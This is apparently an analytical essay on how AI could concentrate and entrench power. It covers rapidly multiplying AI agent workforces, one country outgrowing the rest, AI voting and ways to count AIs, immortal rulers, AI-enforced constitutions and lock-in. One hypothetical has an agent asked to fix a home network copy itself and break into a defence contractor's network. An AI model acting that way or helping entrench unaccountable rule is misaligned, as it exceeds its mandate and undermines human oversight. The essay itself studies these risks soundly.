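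Some rulers' regimes outlived them because they handed power to their sons. When François Duvalier of Haiti died in 1971, his 19-year-old son took over and ruled for fifteen years. The Somoza family controlled Nicaragua for over four decades, and the Kims have ruled North Korea since 1948. The elite may accept an unimpressive heir because they would risk losing everything in an open contest for power.

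Parties can last even longer because they do not depend on one family producing a suitable heir. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. From the 1930s, each president served a single six-year term and in effect chose his successor. Ambitious politicians who stayed loyal could expect another chance in six years, so they had less reason to rebel.

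But a founder who leaves behind a lasting party cannot make it keep his policies. The Communist Party still rules China, though it abandoned some of Mao Zedong's policies after he died in September 1976. Within a month of his death, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, then displaced Hua and let farmers leave the collectives that Mao had forced them into. Jones and Olken report that China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, in the years for which they have data, and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

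## AI workers that can be copied, and rulers who need not die

The world's capacity to run AI agents more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). If it kept growing at that pace, it would multiply nineteenfold in two years, which took the Hutterites 70 years.

Suppose that AI agents do 1 per cent of an economy's work and that the human workforce stays the same size. If the agents' work multiplies by 4.6 each year, the formula for population shares implies that it will reach half of the total in about three years. A human group that starts at 1 per cent of a population and outgrows its neighbours by three percentage points a year would take 153 years to reach half.

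### Why three years is probably too short

The pace should slow, because raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, and the rest of the increase came from newer chips that run agents more efficiently. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If agents' work grew at that rate, it would take five years to go from 1 per cent to half.

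Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, name a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as the main bottleneck in making more of them. Data centres may also take longer to build than the chips that fill them, and customers may not want so many agents.

The number of AI agents that hardware can run is also unlike a count of people, because it depends on which model the hardware runs. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They calculate that the hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best models. Together, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, more than ten times as many, if they were based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The hours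 an agent works are also a poor guide to what it achieves, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

Even if the true rate were only a doubling every year, agents would go from 1 per cent of the work to half in under seven years. Owners could then gain workers faster than anyone has before, a country could outgrow its rivals, and AIs might one day count as citizens.

### Owners whose workforce grows with their chips

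American slaveholders owned their workers, but the number of enslaved people in the United States grew less than sixfold between 1790 and 1860. Employers of free workers have had to hire them away from other employers, who could raise wages to keep them. An AI company can add agents as fast as it can pay for chips and get the electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Some of this money is spent on developing models, so the number of agents the company runs has not necessarily grown as fast.

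Rapid growth also makes leads easier to lose. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in about two and a half years if it began with half its rival's computing power. An owner endangers everyone else only if his AI workforce keeps growing faster than all the others combined.

### One country outgrowing the rest

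Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, argued in 2025 that one country might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without conquering anybody. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one's share never changes. But AI could make growth accelerate, because a bigger economy can run more AI researchers, who find ways to make it grow faster still. A country that starts ahead would then produce a growing share of the world's output.

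Suppose, as an extreme case, that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that the leader starts out twice as large as its rival:

| Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

By the time the leader has grown fiftyfold, its rival has not quite doubled.

The United States has the best starting position. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. If chips did most of the world's work, the United States would have most of the world's workforce, even if its population stayed at about 4 per cent of the world's people.

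The table assumes that the two economies share nothing, which is unrealistic. Ideas leak, and China's best open-weight model was only months behind the leading models in late 2026. The leader also depends on foreign suppliers. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory. These suppliers could slow the leader down for as long as it needed them. Self-reinforcing growth would also eventually run short of energy or materials, which would let others catch up unless the leader had reached new supplies first.

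Other countries might attack before the leader gets too far ahead. In the last section's example, a very patient group would fight if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than about 0.66 percentage points a year. In the table, the rival's share falls much faster than that, from 33 to 25 per cent as the leader doubles in size, which could take a year or two. The leader could promise to be generous later, but this raises the same commitment problem as before, so its rivals would have reason to attack its data centres or cut off its chip supply while they still could.

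### One person, one vote and free copying

So far the agents have been somebody's workers. Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen if some AI systems were conscious, or mattered morally for some other reason, and so had a claim to be treated as people's equals. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Democracies give each citizen an equal vote, let people have as many children as they like, and help those in need without discriminating between them.
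2. Anyone with enough hardware can quickly copy a digital mind, and the copy is an adult from the start.
3. If the three principles in step 1 applied to digital minds, they could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime.
4. They would then be entitled to control the government, including its welfare payments and its property laws.

The three principles are compatible among humans because raising a voter takes eighteen years and a great deal of money.

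The difficulty is clearest with welfare. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays each person $20,000 a year, and 1.9 billion digital minds become eligible. If the budget stays the same, each recipient gets $1,000 a year, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a human. Paying according to need could be worse for humans, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the same money might support a digital mind for a year or a human for a day.

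Goldstein and Salib trust democracy but concede that AI voters could break it. Makers can adjust an AI's preferences much more precisely than parents can shape a child's. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could therefore buy the election. The vote would then no longer be what Acemoglu and Robinson described, a promise that the rich cannot take back. A leader would also have less reason to provide public goods, because creating a majority of AI voters would cost him less than satisfying a majority of the existing ones.

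People have already used companies to cast extra votes. In 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, held a referendum in which companies that owned property could vote, and one property manager cast 31 votes through separate companies. Setting up a company takes paperwork and a fee, whereas a data centre can start a new AI agent in seconds. If each vote took one minute, 100 million sessions running at once could cast 144 billion votes in a day.

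### Counting AIs

Anyone compiling an electoral register of AIs would also have to decide what counts as one voter. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents. By the time the FBI arrives to ask who broke into a defence contractor's network, the small agents no longer exist. The original agent and its copies might count as one actor or eighteen, and the small agents might be actors too, or only tools of the others.

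Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each AI action to a human who can be held accountable for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a court can punish the right one. Humans are easy to pick out because each has one body, but an AI's goals may be spread across many copies, and a single conversation may run on chips in several countries.

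Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and would act only through a secure digital certificate that ties each act to its owners. An AI managing an A-corp would need the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, so it would share the certificate only with AIs whose goals it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave, over time, like a single agent that responds to fines.

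This could work well for liability, because a court only needs to find the entity that will bear the loss. It would not settle who should vote, since an owner could set up a thousand A-corps as easily as one. Proper identification would not prevent this, as the Newark manager's companies were all properly identified.

### Limiting AI votes, or refusing them

Goldstein and Salib would deny the vote to AIs that follow the orders of particular humans, because those AIs would only repeat their owners' votes. For AIs with aims of their own, they suggest capping the AIs' combined share of the vote, limiting how fast they reproduce, or requiring that the political views of new AIs vary at random. A constitution would have to protect these rules, since an AI majority could repeal an ordinary law.

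Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. A rule that would be fair to those humans is probably fair to AIs too. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely ration births or make parents set aside money for each child's needs first. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make each person share one vote with all their copies.

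Sharing one vote among all copies of an AI is the neatest of these remedies, because making another copy then adds no votes. But it requires knowing which AIs are copies of each other. A maker could alter each new AI slightly and claim it was a separate person, so a cap on the total AI vote would be harder to cheat.

The simplest rule is to give AIs no political status. Nobody yet knows whether any AI has interests that a vote would protect, or how to count the voters if some do. Withholding the vote would also be easier to reverse than granting it, since a parliament can extend the vote later but may never be able to take it back from AIs once they are a majority of voters. AIs could still have some protection without the vote. Companies can own property and go to court, though hardly anyone thinks they should elect governments.

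The objection is that rulers have said similar things about people. Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone defending a special privilege for humans should study the older doctrines that excuse the oppression of human groups. They also doubt that closer ties among humans would justify such a privilege, because an AI that has worked in a town's offices for years may belong to the community more than a stranger on another continent does. These are good reasons to keep the question open, but weaker reasons to grant AIs votes now, when whoever controlled the AIs would also control their votes.

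No country currently lets an AI system vote. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that lawmakers consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the European Union did not do so. Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in 2025, though the decree made him responsible for it.

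Owners of AIs could gain political power through them even if AIs cannot vote. Enslaved Americans could not vote, but the Constitution counted each as three-fifths of a person when dividing House seats among the states. In 1793 the slave states had 47 seats instead of the 33 they would have had if only free people had counted. A law that gave regions seats or money according to their AI workforce would favour AI owners in the same way.

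### Undying rulers, designed successors and AI-enforced constitutions

When Mao died, his party stayed in power but abandoned many of his policies. William MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how advanced AI could end this kind of turnover.

He asks readers to imagine that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have copied his mind into a computer or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

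A ruler who preferred to retire could design his successors. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their values, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's values too. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship of this kind might hardly need secret police, since its subjects would sincerely support it. He also worries that well-meaning people might give every new mind the moral beliefs of the day, even though moral progress may depend on new generations who see things differently.

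Lastly, a government could make a constitution enforce itself:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to want to uphold it.
2. It builds every military and police AI to obey the constitution, and to stop anyone from building AIs that do not.
3. It stores copies of the first AI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It wakes an original copy from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted.

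MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. The comparison also shows a weakness, since Madison's ghost could say what he meant in 1787 but would have no settled view on facial recognition. Somebody would still have to interpret his answer.

MacAskill uses the definition of "lock-in" from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller range of outcomes is likely afterwards. The world can keep changing after a lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, the winner's government might keep changing for centuries, but the victory could still have ruled out most of the futures that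 were possible before. A locked-in feature may also be good, such as a ban on slavery.

### How safe a ruler would have to be

Immortality alone would achieve much less than this. Kokkonen and Sundell's figures for eldest sons imply that domestic rivals had about a 0.7 per cent chance of deposing a king each year. A king who faced the same risk but never aged would have an even chance of staying in power for about 94 years, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying for a thousand years. To have an even chance of ruling for a thousand years, he would have to cut the annual risk to 0.07 per cent. These figures exclude the risk from foreign invaders.

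MacAskill answers that rulers could use each period of safety to prepare a longer one. A world government that was secure for ten years might use the time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, however long, its chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, would be 48 per cent, and it would almost certainly fall in the end. If that chance started at 10 per cent and halved with each period, the government would have an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever.

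The risk might fall like this if rebellions and foreign rivals were the main threats and AI removed both. It would fall more slowly if the main threat were the government's own mistakes, which a regime has trouble noticing when nobody can criticise it. MacAskill replies that AI would forecast disasters much better and that new inventions would eventually run out, which would leave fewer surprises. He is not confident that any of these developments will happen, but he thinks them likely enough that events this century will resolve about a third of the current uncertainty about how good the future will be.

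### Whether lock-in needs a dominant power first

Goldstein and Salib object that *AGI and Lock-in* starts by assuming a "dominant institution" that nobody can challenge militarily or economically. No such institution has ever existed, so they think the important question is how one could arise, which has more to do with politics than with AI. They see no obvious way for this to happen in a world of liberal democracies, where elections, courts and individual rights exist largely to prevent anyone from becoming dominant. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values might agree to set up such an institution and have AIs guarantee the agreement. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people who can already use contracts and laws would want an agreement they could never renegotiate.

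This is a strong objection to the idea that technology alone leads to lock-in. But a dominant institution could arise without everyone's agreement if one country outgrew the others, or if a small group seized a leading country with AI's help. Goldstein and Salib's reassurance also applies only to AI that emerges in liberal democracies and stays under their control.

A ruler could also lock in his power at home without dominating the world. MacAskill notes that a single country could use AI to entrench its government, which would last as long as the country could defend itself against others. If defence became much easier than attack, many countries could do this at once. The Kims, for example, dominate no other country, but with loyal AI police and a leader who did not age, a regime like theirs might never end. For the people under it, this would be little different from one regime permanently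 controlling the world.

MacAskill thinks two countries might also bind each other to a treaty by building their armies and police forces out of AIs that both sides had inspected and that would refuse to break it. This would solve the commitment problem between a rising power and a declining one, because the rising power could no longer break its promises. Goldstein and Salib's doubt about permanent deals applies less here, since a country that expects to be much weaker in ten years has good reason to want a promise that lasts.

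### When the fastest grower wins

Even if nobody gained lasting control, competition might decide what sort of agents ended up with most of the power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that those who care about anything besides growth could lose to those who don't. He distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would rather stop and could agree to do so. For the harder case, he gives the example of a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Others could not bargain with it to slow down, because it wants the very consumption that they consider wasteful.

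Decent agents might also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or steal, stop to think about whether a plan is cruel, or use resources to protect fragile humans. Paul Christiano describes a milder version of the same idea, in which savers slowly acquire nearly everything because they spend less than other people.

We can use the population formula to estimate how quickly such a handicap would matter. Suppose one owner's agents grow 4.6-fold each year, while everyone else diverts a tenth of their growth to other purposes, so theirs grow 4.24-fold. If the first owner starts with 1 per cent of all agents, he reaches half after 56 years. But by then the total number of agents would have grown by a factor of more than 10³⁵, which no supply of chips on Earth could support. Small differences in ruthlessness therefore matter mainly over very long periods, or in space. To gain a majority within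 a few decades, a locust would need a large advantage, and the others would have time to notice it.

Carlsmith's remedy is to stop such agents from arising, or at least from growing strong. That might mean banning people from creating them and limiting reproduction, military build-ups or the settlement of space. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The authorities would need extraordinary foresight, and people who call for central control usually imagine a better version than they get. The result might be tyranny or a world that never learned anything new. He adds that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, since the locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require considerable restraint on competition.

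A single authority able to stop every fast-growing rival would be the dominant institution that lock-in requires. Several powers could instead enforce the same limits at home and inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some of their missiles from 1988. AI would be harder to inspect than those missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed, because a government could hide copies of a forbidden AI on a few disks.
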